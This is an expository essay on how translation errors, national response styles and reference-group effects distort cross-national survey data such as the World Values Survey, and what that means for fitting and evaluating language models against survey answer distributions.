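The simplest outside check on a single question is to read the questionnaire itself. The World Values Survey puts most of its local-language versions online, so anyone who reads Persian or Vietnamese can look up what the interviewers asked. The sociologist Charles Kurzman did so in an article for Good Authority, after noticing very odd figures on support for military government. The English master version lists "having the army rule" as a way of governing a country. In 2001, 99% of Vietnamese respondents said this was good or very good, which would make them the most authoritarian people in the world.

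The Vietnamese interviewers asked about "vai trò của quân đội", the role of the military. Kurzman found similar errors in other countries with extreme results.

| Country | Earlier wording | In favour | Later wording | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | the role of the military (2001) | 99% | not found, probably more accurate (2006) | about 33% |
| Iran | strong government (2000) | about 83% | military government (2007) | about 33% |
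| Albania | having military rules (1998) | about 83% | having a military regime (2002) | about 13% |
| Indonesia | having clear rules concerning the armed forces (2001) | 96% | the same without "clear" (2006) | 95% |
| Jordan | army rule (2001) | 59% | army rule (2007) | 74% |

Two neighbouring questions in the Vietnamese survey had the same fault. "A strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections" had been translated as "the role of a leader", and approval fell from 99% in 2001 to 9% in 2006. Approval of letting experts make the decisions fell from 98% to 33%.

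Jordan is a useful comparison because the Arabic translation was straightforward and stayed the same. Support rose by 15 points there in six years, so opinion on this subject can shift considerably without a change in translation. But support fell by 50 points or more in Vietnam, Iran and Albania, and Kurzman points out that no leap in economic development or turnover of generations could explain those drops.

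Indonesia is the more worrying case because the mistake stayed in the questionnaire and the answers remained stable. A check for stability over time would have passed the faulty Indonesian figure and flagged Albania, where someone had corrected the wording. Liu and colleagues report that WVS policy is for countries to reuse the previous wave's translation of any repeated question, so that changes in wording don't look like changes in opinion. This is sensible for studying trends, but it also carries unnoticed mistakes from one wave to the next.

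Before the mistake came to light, Inglehart and Welzel had suggested a plausible cultural explanation for the erroneous Vietnamese figure, that the army was a symbol of national liberation. Correcting the figure helped their wider argument, because a weak correlation that counted against it had depended entirely on Vietnam. Research that compares dozens of countries can often withstand one bad case, but a developer who tunes a model to the Vietnamese data would build the full error into it.

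These cases don't show how common mistranslation is, because Kurzman looked for extreme levels and improbable jumps. A translation error that shifted a country's result by eight points would have looked like ordinary opinion. Sometimes even a large jump is hard to interpret. In Pakistan, support for army rule fell from 40% in 1997 to 4% in 2001. A military coup between the two surveys may have changed opinion, and Kurzman could not find the local questionnaires online to check the wording.

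### Words without an exact counterpart

"The role of the military" is a plain mistake that a better translator could have fixed, but other differences have no fix. Respondents in Peru chose from a list the qualities that children should learn at home. In 1996 the list translated "unselfishness" as "pensar en los otros, altruismo" (thinking of others, altruism), and 16% chose it. In 2001 the translation was "solidaridad" (solidarity), and 50% chose it, though neither translation is plainly wrong. The same list supplies one of the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, but the map uses only four of the qualities, and unselfishness is not one of them.

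Kurzman also describes work by Jon Mellon, then a graduate student, on the phrase "a society in which ideas count more than money". Of nine translations, the Polish and Russian used the word for ideals, and the Chinese used "jīngshén", which usually means spirit. Using large collections of text, Mellon showed that these words appear alongside different words than "ideas" does in English. But "ideals" may express the intended thought better in Polish, so researchers can't settle such cases with a dictionary.

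The moral vocabulary of the big surveys raises the same difficulty. WVS respondents rate how justifiable abortion, homosexuality or a man beating his wife is, from 1 to 10. Pew respondents say whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The two scales don't match even in English. Someone who thinks an act is wrong but can imagine a case that would excuse it might reasonably answer 3 to the WVS and "unacceptable" to Pew. The WVS scale also has no equivalent of Pew's "not a moral issue", so respondents who hold that view have to choose a number that doesn't express it. If the nearest word for "justifiable" in another language means something closer to "excusable" or "lawful", translation would shift the answers again.

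*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports that Kenyans gave wife-beating an average of 3.44 on the ten-point scale, with a wide spread, compared with 2.23 in Nigeria and 2.31 in Bangladesh. The most common answer worldwide is 1. Some of the Kenyan figure surely reflects real tolerance, but the average can't separate people who approve of the act from people who thought of circumstances that might excuse it. To tell them apart, interviewers would have to ask respondents how they understood the question's wording.

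Translators usually have a ready word for "democracy", but respondents disagree about what it covers, as Sokolov's work on authoritarian notions of democracy illustrates. In Vietnam, more than 90% of respondents approved of a democratic political system in both 2001 and 2006, while approval of other forms of government changed sharply between the two surveys. Such broad approval of democracy is weak evidence of which institutions respondents want.

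The map's question on the importance of God is easy for a Christian or a Muslim to answer, but a Buddhist or someone who worships several gods has no obvious answer. In some languages, the translator must also choose between a name for the one God and a general word for gods. A low answer may therefore come from an atheist or from a devout person whose religion doesn't fit the question, and both count as secular on the map.

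### Countries that share a language

Reading questionnaires reveals differences in wording, but not how much they matter. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) examined this statistically, using the 21 portraits with which the European Social Survey measures Schwartz's values. The data came from two survey rounds, each with about 17,000 respondents from ten countries or parts of countries. Some of these, such as Germany, Austria and German-speaking Switzerland, share a language. If translation does harm, pairs that share a language should pass tests of invariance more often than pairs that don't.

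| Values whose averages were not comparable | 30 pairs with different languages | 16 pairs with the same language |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 73% | 50% |
| At least two | 33% | 13% |
| Three or more | 20% | 0% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is small. An ordinary chi-squared test on the first row gives a p-value of about 0.11, which overstates the evidence because the same countries appear in several pairs.

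The eight failures behind the 50% all came from the twelve French- and German-speaking pairs, since English- and Dutch-speaking pairs passed for every value in both rounds. The failure rate for those twelve pairs was 67%, hardly better than the rate for pairs with different languages. Translation can't explain why Germans, Austrians and German-speaking Swiss are hard to compare, unless their national versions of the German text differ in ways that affect their answers.

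Davidov and De Beuckelaer acknowledge that their design can't show how much of the advantage comes from the shared language, because countries that share a language usually have much else in common. They cite an earlier study of a multinational company's employees, in which a questionnaire on working climate was comparable across Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States but never across countries with different languages. In that study, culture made little further difference once language was taken into account. But employees of one firm are a narrow group, and questions about working climate are very different from questions about abortion.

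### Translated answer options

Translators also have to deal with the answer options. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, studied this with data from more than 40 countries in the International Social Survey Programme. Between the neutral option and the strongest ones, some language versions used "agree" and "disagree", while others used "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree".

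A person who simply agrees can find a fitting answer on the first scale. On the second, "somewhat" may sound too weak, so "strongly agree" becomes the better fit. As Villar predicted, versions with the extra word produced more answers at the end points but no more agreement overall. She had also expected fewer neutral answers, but the data did not support that. In a separate analysis of eight statements about women in the labour force, the extra word made the answer options less informative about people's underlying attitude.

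The labels were not randomly assigned, so a national tendency to give emphatic answers could explain part of the result. But the labels also varied between survey modules, which suggests that they reflect translators' choices more than national character. Any effect of the labels directly distorts a survey target. If 40% of a country would have said "agree" and a quarter of them move to "strongly agree" because of the label, 10% of the country's answers shift by one scale point without any change in what people think.

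Not every feature of a language matters in this way. In an experiment published in the 2018 journal issue on comparability edited by Meuleman and colleagues, Dagmar Krebs and Yaacov Bachner varied the direction of the answer scale for German and Israeli students. The order of the options affected answers in much the same way in both groups, although Hebrew is read from right to left.

### The same people in two languages

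The best way to hold culture constant is to question the same people in two languages. In the same journal issue, Diana Zavala-Rojas reports on 255 bilingual members of an immigrant panel in the Netherlands. They answered questions about politics in Dutch, then questions on unrelated subjects, and then the political questions again in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish. The political questions covered trust in parliament, parties and the police, satisfaction with the economy, the government and democracy, and how much each of these needed to change.

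Average answers differed little between the two languages. The largest reported difference was in political satisfaction, which averaged 3.61 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language on an eleven-point scale. Individual answers were less stable. After correction for random error in the separate questions, the Dutch and second-language measures correlated at 0.78 for trust, 0.79 for satisfaction, and 0.64 and 0.71 for the two sets of questions on the need for change.

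Zavala-Rojas concludes that different interview languages call up different associations. That may be right, but nobody in the study answered in Dutch both times, so it is unknown how far below 1 the correlations would have been without a change of language. Everyone also answered in Dutch first, and the groups were too small to analyse each language separately.

The averages are reassuring, and they are the more relevant result for distributional matching, which isn't affected when individuals swap places within the distribution. But they come from questions about Dutch institutions, which may be the easy cases. Most earlier experiments with bilinguals, which Zavala-Rojas reviews, compared Chinese with English or Spanish with English and repeatedly found that language shifted answers about cultural values, personality and identity. Studies of physical and mental health found no such effect.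 One proposed explanation is that using a language reminds people which answers its speakers approve of. If so, questions about God and homosexuality are more susceptible to language effects than questions about the police.

Many of those experiments compared raw averages without checking that the questions worked the same way in both languages. Their results also may not apply to someone in Ankara who speaks only Turkish, because bilinguals are unusual. Some research suggests that only bilinguals who have absorbed both cultures change their outlook with the language.

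### Team translation

Survey organisations know all this and have tightened their procedures. The current standard is a team method called TRAPD, after its five steps, which the European Values Study's *The TRAPD method for survey translation* sets out as follows:

1. Translation: at least two people independently draft a version.
2. Review: the translators and a reviewer compare the drafts and agree on a text.
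3. Adjudication: an adjudicator, often the reviewer, checks that text against the master questionnaire and approves it.
4. Pretest: in many countries, interviewers try it out on a small group, and the team corrects it.
5. Documentation: the team keeps the drafts, comments and reasons.

Comparing independent drafts is a good way to expose careless reading, because two translators are unlikely to misread the same word. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)* describes how "wealthy" was misread as "healthy" in one country's translation, and other countries with the same language then copied the error. In another case, "wanting a job" became "waiting for a job". Comparing drafts would very probably have caught "the role of the military" too.

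It is weaker against errors that look correct to everyone on the team. In the European Values Study, Spain's results for a question on loyalty looked inconsistent with the rest of its answers, and the Spanish word turned out to suggest sexual faithfulness. In another case, a translator turned "you can't be too careful in dealing with people" into a phrase about strangers. That sentence is part of the standard question on trust, which is also one of the map's ten questions. Some languages have no adverb that works like "extremely" with both "good" and "bad", so the team can only choose the best available option and record why.

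Most of the questions in the 2017 European Values Study came from earlier waves, and for these the teams skipped the translation method's first step and reviewed the old translation. Although the value portraits that Davidov and De Beuckelaer tested had also gone through a rigorous translation procedure, most of the pairs with different languages failed on at least one value. Haas, in *Übersetzungsprobleme in der interkulturellen Befragung* (2009), compared the German and English questionnaires of the 2006 World Values Survey and found bias despite scrupulous procedures.

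### English questions paired with other people's answers

Language models add another problem because they are usually given the English master version of a question together with answers that respondents gave to a Vietnamese or Arabic version. If a developer had trained a model on the 2001 army question, the training example would have paired "having the army rule" with 99% approval in Vietnam. The model would have learned a falsehood about the Vietnamese, and nobody could have detected the error from the English text.

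GlobalOpinionQA provides its questions in English. When Durmus and colleagues also tested Russian, Chinese and Turkish, they had the model translate the questions, because human translations weren't available for all of them, and native speakers on the team checked the results. The translations were competent but may not have matched the wording that respondents heard. Most of the dataset comes from Pew, which did not make its local-language questionnaires widely available when Kurzman wrote, so outsiders would have had difficulty checking them. Later datasets reuse GlobalOpinionQA's questions. For example, *Beyond Words* (2025), which tests models that process images as well as text, takes its WVS questions from there.

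Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, fine-tuned seven models to predict survey answers from 65 countries using questions in English. They repeated this with two of the models using the official Chinese questionnaire, and had another language model translate the questions missing from that questionnaire. The results were nearly identical. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, average similarity to the human answers was 0.823 in English and 0.816 in Chinese.

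Cao and colleagues take this to mean that models are not very sensitive to language in this task. But they paired both the Chinese and English wordings with answers from every country, including Egypt and Peru. Both were in the wrong language for nearly every country, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of using the right one. Ziaei, who trained models on individual answers from twelve countries, lists using only English prompts as a limitation of the study.

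A few researchers have matched the language of the prompts to the language of the survey interviews. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) uses the five most common interview languages of WVS wave 7 in part of its training. Liu and colleagues went furthest, testing the WVS's own translations in eight languages on ten countries where all the interviews had been in a single language. Switching from English to these translations brought models closer to the country's answers in more than 82% of 240 comparisons, but the gains were modest. With no other instructions, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany.

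Wedgwood and colleagues found less encouraging results. They compared each model's answers with those of people interviewed in the same language, and measured how the fit changed when they switched the prompt from English to that language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fit improved by 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and worsened for the other three models, by up to 0.034 for Qwen3-235B. Switching languages changed the answers by more than 0.1 on average, but mostly did not bring them closer to those of people who spoke the language. The two studies also differ in method, since Liu and colleagues had models estimate a whole distribution while Wedgwood and colleagues scored single answers.

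Even the favourable result has two possible explanations. The official Chinese text may help because it is the wording that Chinese respondents answered, or because any Chinese text steers a model towards Chinese opinions. To tell which, a researcher would have to give a model both the official wording and a new Chinese translation of the English, and compare its answers on the questions where the two wordings differ most.

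## Studies of how people in different countries use answer scales

Two people who hold the same opinion can answer the same well-translated question differently, one choosing "agree strongly" and the other "agree". The main response styles are acquiescence (agreeing with statements regardless of their content), extreme responding (choosing the end points of a scale) and midpoint responding (choosing the middle). When a response style is more common in one country than in another, it shifts answers to a whole set of questions at once, and tests of measurement invariance tend to miss this kind of bias.

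### How researchers measure a style

A single answer can't reveal a style, since someone who strongly agrees that religion matters may simply mean it. The cheap method is to take statements on unrelated subjects and count how often a person agrees or picks an end point. The better method uses statements worded in opposite directions. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, subtract the number of "disagree" answers from the number of "agree" answers and divide by the number of statements. They do this separately for the positive and negative statements, then average the two results:

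acquiescence = ½ × [(agree − disagree) / total, positive statements + (agree − disagree) / total, negative statements]

The index runs from −1 to 1. A consistent respondent who agrees with four of five positive statements and one of five negative ones scores (0.6 − 0.6) / 2 = 0. A respondent who agrees with four of five in both sets scores 0.6. Extreme responding is the share of end-point answers, averaged across the two sets. Midpoint responding is the share of middle answers, averaged the same way.

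### Differences between countries

Harzing's mail survey of 26 countries, published in 2006, found large differences in how people use answer scales. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2022), Harzing recounts that people in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle of the scale and avoided the ends, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the reverse. A national figure can mix several styles, since Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays.

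Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen (2004), in *Response Styles in Rating Scales*, found a similar divide within Europe. They used three marketing datasets with representative samples from Greece, Italy, Spain, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Acquiescence and extreme responding were both more common in the Mediterranean countries.

*Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) makes a much larger comparison, using eight multinational surveys. One of them, the 2008 European Values Study, had 51,076 respondents in 45 countries. The paper computes nine indices of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The indices agreed well enough to average (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such agreement, was 0.87). Average acquiescence tended to be higher in countries with a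 lower Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy (the correlation was −0.55).

Respondents also agree more in countries that score low on Inglehart's measure of secular values. He and colleagues found 13 correlations between acquiescence and published value scores, but nine lost statistical significance after they accounted for development. Poverty may independently produce both traditional values and a habit of agreeing, or the habit may have produced part of the apparent link between poverty and traditional values. The correlations are consistent with either explanation.

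Researchers could subtract each country's level of acquiescence if that level were fixed, and there is some evidence that it is. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which national estimates from different surveys correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7. But those surveys used similar rating scales, and the 2016 study also examines what happens when the format changes.

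A study of 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations compared response styles in two formats. Participants rated 19 statements from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and also rated how much they resembled the people described in Schwartz's 21 portraits. About a quarter of the variation in both acquiescence (agreeing regardless of content) and extreme responding (choosing the ends of the scale) was between cultural groups. Acquiescence with the statements was highest in cultures that prize harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, while acquiescence with the portraits was highest in cultures that prize self-reliance and consistency. A group's acquiescence in one format was a poor predictor of its acquiescence in the other, but its level of extreme responding was largely similar in both.

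The study's samples don't represent nations, because the researchers recruited people through their own networks and community groups, and its measure counts anyone who truly identifies with most of the portraits as acquiescent. Still, Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style changed with the format of the question. Acquiescence also varies by topic. In the 16 countries for which Van Dijk and colleagues could compare five topics, it averaged from 0.07 on the role of government to 0.20 on social inequality. A single correction for each country would therefore be wrong for many questions.

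### What extreme responding does to a target

Suppose people in two invented countries, A and B, hold identical opinions, but half of those in B who would otherwise answer "agree" or "disagree" choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" instead.

| | Disagree strongly (1) | Disagree (2) | Neither (3) | Agree (4) | Agree strongly (5) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
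| Country A | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| Country B | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 3.3 | 1.49 |

The means differ by only 0.1, but the standard deviation is about a quarter larger in B. The running totals are 10, 30, 50 and 90% in A and 20, 30, 50 and 70% in B, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.30 scale points. More generally, if a share *s* of the moderate answers moves to the end points:

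difference in means = *s* × (share agreeing − share disagreeing)

Wasserstein distance = *s* × (share agreeing + share disagreeing)

The shares in the formulas are the shares of respondents in A who choose the moderate options. With *s* at one half, the formulas give 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.1 and 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. If equal numbers agreed and disagreed, the means would be identical, but the Wasserstein distance would not shrink. Extreme responding therefore distorts distributional matching more than it distorts country averages such as those on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Acquiescence distorts both, because it pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

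A model trained on both rows, each labelled with its country's name, would learn that half of B's people hold strong views, compared with a fifth of A's, and might generalize this to new questions. On Liu and colleagues' scale, a model that reproduced A's answers perfectly would score 0.925 for B, losing 0.075 only because of the difference in style. In their tests, GPT-5 fell short of a perfect match by an average of 0.14. The shift in this example is deliberately large, but it shows that style could account for a sizeable part of a gap like GPT-5's.

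### Ways to correct for style

The simplest remedy for acquiescence is to balance the wording, so that half the statements favour a view and half oppose it. Acquiescence then raises agreement with both halves, and cancels out when the analyst reverse-scores one half and averages all the answers. As Smith and colleagues warn, controlling for acquiescence on agree-disagree scales does not remove differences in extreme responding.

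In a 2009 study, Harzing and 26 collaborators found that offering seven answer options instead of five reduced the use of middle and end points but had very little effect on people's tendency to agree, while asking people to rank the options eliminated all of these differences between countries. This is partly because everyone who ranks four goals must use each rank once. But ranking also discards information, since a person who cares passionately about all four goals can give the same ranking as a person who hardly cares about any.

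Researchers can apply within-person centring to existing survey data by subtracting each person's average answer from each of that person's answers, so that 5, 5 and 4 become the same as 4, 4 and 3. Schwartz justifies this for his value surveys by arguing that people differ in which values they put first, but nobody has more values than anyone else. This is reasonable for a broad list of values, but centring a narrow list can remove real differences in opinion. If the only items were divorce, abortion and homosexuality, someone who thinks all three are fully justifiable would get the same three zeros as someone who thinks none of them ever is. Centred scores also no longer match the survey's answer options, so a developer can't compare them directly with the probability that a model gives to "agree".

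A more careful approach is to estimate style and attitude together. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out a simple version:

answer = midpoint + direction × (attitude − midpoint) + bias + error

The direction is +1 for a statement that favours the attitude and −1 for one that opposes it. If a person answers 5 to the first kind and 3 to the second on a five-point scale, the average is 4, which is 1 above the midpoint, so the bias is 1. Half the difference is also 1, so the attitude is 3 + 1 = 4. Smith and colleagues prefer such models to centring because they can allow style and attitude to be correlated, so they are less likely to remove real differences. But they need a balance of statements for and against the attitude, and extreme responding is harder to model. Smith and colleagues also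 note that the World Values Survey does not model style, which amounts to treating acquiescence as part of the values it measures.

### The objection that style is communication

Some researchers would defend that assumption. Van Dijk and colleagues quote Peter Smith's earlier view that acquiescence is "an expression of the differing styles of communication" of national cultures. If people in one country usually express agreement forcefully, a correction that tones down their answers removes something real about how they communicate.

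The objection is stronger for extreme responding than for acquiescence. Extreme responding carried over between formats in the 55 cultural groups, and *Response Styles and Personality Traits* lists studies that link it to decisiveness and intolerance of ambiguity. Acquiescence isn't mere carelessness either, since Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, report a study in which it was stable in the same people over four years. They also note a problem with the personality research. Psychologists usually measure personality with rating scales, which are open to the same response styles.

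Even if response style is a form of communication, it doesn't follow that a model should learn it from a survey target. A model could reasonably adopt a more emphatic tone with users who speak emphatically, but matching survey distributions trains it to treat these users as having stronger opinions about abortion or immigration. The mistake is worse with acquiescence, because a person who agrees with a statement and then with its opposite may be showing courtesy to the interviewer but hasn't expressed two beliefs. The objection is a good reason to be wary of correcting for style, but it gives little support for treating uncorrected answers as opinions.

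### Which questions are most exposed

The World Values Survey and Pew use many question formats, so a developer who can't correct the answers can still choose which questions to use. The ordering below is a judgment based on the studies above, since no experiment has ranked these particular questions.

| Format | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a statement | WVS: employers should favour nationals over immigrants | Acquiescence and extreme responding |
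| Ten points, with labels only at the ends | WVS: is abortion justifiable? | Extreme and midpoint responding |
| Four labelled steps | WVS: how much do you trust your family? | Extreme responding |
| Choice between alternatives | Pew: a good democracy or a strong economy | Little, apart from the order of the options |
| Ranking | WVS: first and second choice of national goals | Very little |

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, cite more than five decades of research on the bias in agree-disagree questions. They examine an alternative in which the answer options refer directly to what is being measured, for example by asking how important something is instead of whether the respondent agrees that it is important. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite evidence that a tendency to choose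 the midpoint emerges on scales with nine or more options, and that labelling every option reduces the tendency to choose the extremes.

None of the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map uses an agree-disagree format, which counts in the map's favour. But three use ten-point scales. Where most people disapprove of abortion or homosexuality, a habit of choosing end points pulls the average further towards "never" and makes the country look more traditional than it is. For four-step questions, a developer can partly correct for this habit by merging "completely" with "somewhat" and matching only the direction of opinion. The model then learns nothing about intensity, which is the part of the answer that extreme responding distorts.

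### Language models' own response styles

Models also have answering habits, which often differ from people's. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, put 62 WVS questions to nine models in 167,400 simulated interviews. When they reversed the order of the options, every model chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was 27% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and more than 2,000% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the scale moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. The study then used each order for half of its samples, a simple fix that any evaluator could copy.

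The evidence on whether language models tend to agree, as people do, is mixed. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts and found no human-like acquiescence. In English, the models tended to answer "no", and four of the five did so even when the question was "do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that the median generative model agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.21 of a human standard deviation. It also found a much larger difference in extreme responding, with people choosing end points 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini only 2.4%.

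Meyer and colleagues applied their equation to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered a 300-item personality questionnaire with nearly balanced wording. Response bias accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. The models hardly differed in the traits themselves, which explains part of the contrast. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, and on two of the five traits their typical bias was no larger than a person's. The questionnaire didn't cover social values, but the same problem arises wherever a model leans towards one end of a scale.

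How researchers extract a model's answers can matter more than the differences between countries. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a Mistral model reason before answering World Values Survey questions. The model's mean squared distance from American averages was 0.022 when he sampled many responses and 0.188 when he took only the most probable output. The largest distance between any two of the six countries in the study was 0.069, between Germany and Iran.

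An alignment score can depend on how both people and models use the answer scale. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. They also scored an artificial model that always chose the midpoint, regardless of the question. It was closer to some social groups than to others because some groups use the ends of the scale more. They conclude that extreme responding doesn't explain their main findings but may contribute to the results for models that tend to choose middle answers, such as Mistral Large. That model and the three Claude models had the highest scores, at about 0.70 to 0.75, while the other six scored between 0.58 and 0.61. A midpoint answer is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer, so a model that stays near the middle can look well aligned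 without sharing many people's opinions.

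## Tests of whether people rate themselves against their own compatriots

Even a respondent with no response style needs a standard to judge herself against. Two past waves of the World Values Survey asked people how much they resembled someone to whom tradition is important. Traditionalism has no standard unit, so a respondent compares herself with the people around her. If they all keep the old customs, she may call herself average, but in a less traditional society she might answer "very much like me". Psychologists call this distortion the reference-group effect.

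In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) use height to illustrate how people rate themselves against their compatriots. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels tall in a country where men average 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels short in one where they average 6 feet. If a survey asks both men whether they are tall, the shorter man gives the higher rating.

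A rough formula shows how much damage this can do:

answer = constant + own level − *w* × average level of compatriots

Suppose devotion to tradition averages 7 in country A and 5 in country B on some absolute scale. The gap between the two countries' average answers is then (1 − *w*) × 2. If people ignore their compatriots (*w* = 0), the survey shows the full gap of 2. The gap halves at *w* = 0.5, disappears at *w* = 1, and reverses above 1, so that the less traditional country appears more traditional. Two people in the same country who differ by one point still differ by one point whatever *w* is, because they have the same compatriots. A survey can therefore rank people correctly within each country and still get the comparison between countries wrong.

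### Chinese, Japanese and North American self-ratings

To detect the effect, researchers need some other evidence of how two societies differ. In 1997 Peng, Nisbett and Wong checked several ways of measuring values, including rankings, ratings and choices in concrete scenarios, against the predictions of experts who knew both China and the United States. According to Heine and colleagues, who include Peng, choices in the scenarios matched the predictions, but the standard value measures explained virtually none of the variation in them. On the standard measures, for example, Singaporean Chinese were more likely than Americans to value choosing their own goals, and Americans were more likely than Chinese to value humility.

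Peng and his co-authors offered two explanations but tested neither. One was that people compare themselves with their compatriots. The other was deprivation, meaning that people value what they lack, as hungry people value food. Deprivation is a separate problem for value surveys, and it could affect rankings as much as ratings.

Heine and colleagues tested the first explanation using what they call the common view that East Asians are more interdependent (more attached to group harmony and obligations) and North Americans more independent. Published self-ratings did not support this view. Of the 76 comparisons they found, 42 went in the expected direction, about what chance would produce.

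They then gave 23 statements from a standard questionnaire to 14 professors who specialised in Japan, none of them psychologists. These experts had spent an average of about 24 years in Japan and 26 in North America. For every statement, most of them chose the country that the common view predicts, and for 16 of the statements at least 95% did.

In the next study, 27 Canadians of European descent who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada rated themselves on those 16 statements three times. One version was the ordinary questionnaire, another began each statement with "compared to most Japanese", and another began each with "compared to most North Americans".

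| Compared with | Independence: Canadians | Independence: Japanese | Interdependence: Canadians | Interdependence: Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 3.79 | 2.99 | 3.21 | 2.98 |
| People in the other country | 3.81 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 3.24 |
| People in their own country | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.62 |

The ordinary version of the questionnaire gave only weak support to the common view that Canadians are more independent and Japanese people more interdependent, since the Canadians scored higher on both scales. When the same people compared themselves with people in the other country, both differences matched that view. When they compared themselves with their own compatriots, the difference in independence disappeared and the Canadians scored clearly higher on interdependence. This makes sense for people who have lived abroad, since a Japanese student who has chosen Vancouver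 may well feel unlike most people at home.

The obvious weakness of naming a comparison group is that people told to think of "most Japanese" may think of a stereotype. Heine and colleagues therefore pooled earlier questionnaires that named no comparison group, completed by 1,280 participants in Canada and 551 in Japan. They reasoned that people in the same country judge themselves by the same standard, so differences between cultural groups should show up more clearly within a country than between countries. The last column below, calculated from their averages, is the gap between the two groups in independence minus interdependence. The subtraction cancels acquiescence, which is low in Japan. The last row is also an addition to their comparisons.

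| Groups compared | Independence | Interdependence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-Canadians and Asian-Canadians | 3.46 and 3.23 | 3.19 and 3.34 | 0.38 |
| Japanese who had lived in the West and those who had not | 3.34 and 3.10 | 3.11 and 3.23 | 0.36 |
| All Canadians and all Japanese | 3.37 and 3.19 | 3.29 and 3.15 | 0.04 |
| European-Canadians and Japanese who had not lived in the West | 3.46 and 3.10 | 3.19 and 3.23 | 0.40 |

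Heine and colleagues emphasise the near-zero gap between the two countries, but it is that small partly because their Canadian group includes Asian-Canadians and their Japanese group includes people who had lived in the West. Without these people the gap is 0.40, slightly more than the gaps within each country. That is still surprisingly small, since growing up in the other country should matter much more than spending a year or so abroad. The result fits better with the view that people's rating themselves against compatriots hides some of the difference between the countries than with the view that it hides all of it.

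### Evidence that doesn't rely on experts

Some psychologists think the self-ratings are right and the experts are wrong. They regard Japanese collectivism as a stereotype from the decades before 1945, or as a tradition that has since faded. Heine and colleagues reply that experiments on conformity, attention and motivation also support the experts' view, and that only self-ratings consistently contradict it.

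Researchers can also use the reference-group effect to explain away results that contradict their theory. *Narcissism in independent and interdependent cultures*, which compares Germany and Japan, suggests that reference groups may explain why Japanese participants scored higher on entitlement, but considers this unlikely for the results that matched its predictions. A researcher who invokes the effect only when the data disagree with a theory cannot discover that the theory is wrong. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) offers a rival explanation, attributing odd differences between American and Japanese personality scores to halo bias, a tendency to describe oneself favourably on everything.

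The best evidence therefore comes from studies that don't rely on opinions about national character. *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures* (Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, 2022) used data from 229,685 students. In 562 Mexican high schools, it compared students with those who had attended the same school a year earlier or later. Students with better grades rated themselves higher on perseverance (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), but students whose schoolmates had better grades rated themselves lower (−0.25).

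In an American school district, the effect came only from the respondent's classmates, and it was smaller (−0.06). Students with high-achieving classmates also thought "a lot of homework" meant more hours. In a third study, of 15 American charter schools, students who reported more self-control than their schoolmates were more likely to finish college within six years, but schools with higher average self-reported self-control had lower graduation rates. Greater self-control on a behavioural task, in which students chose between easy arithmetic and videos or games, predicted a higher chance of graduating both within and between schools.

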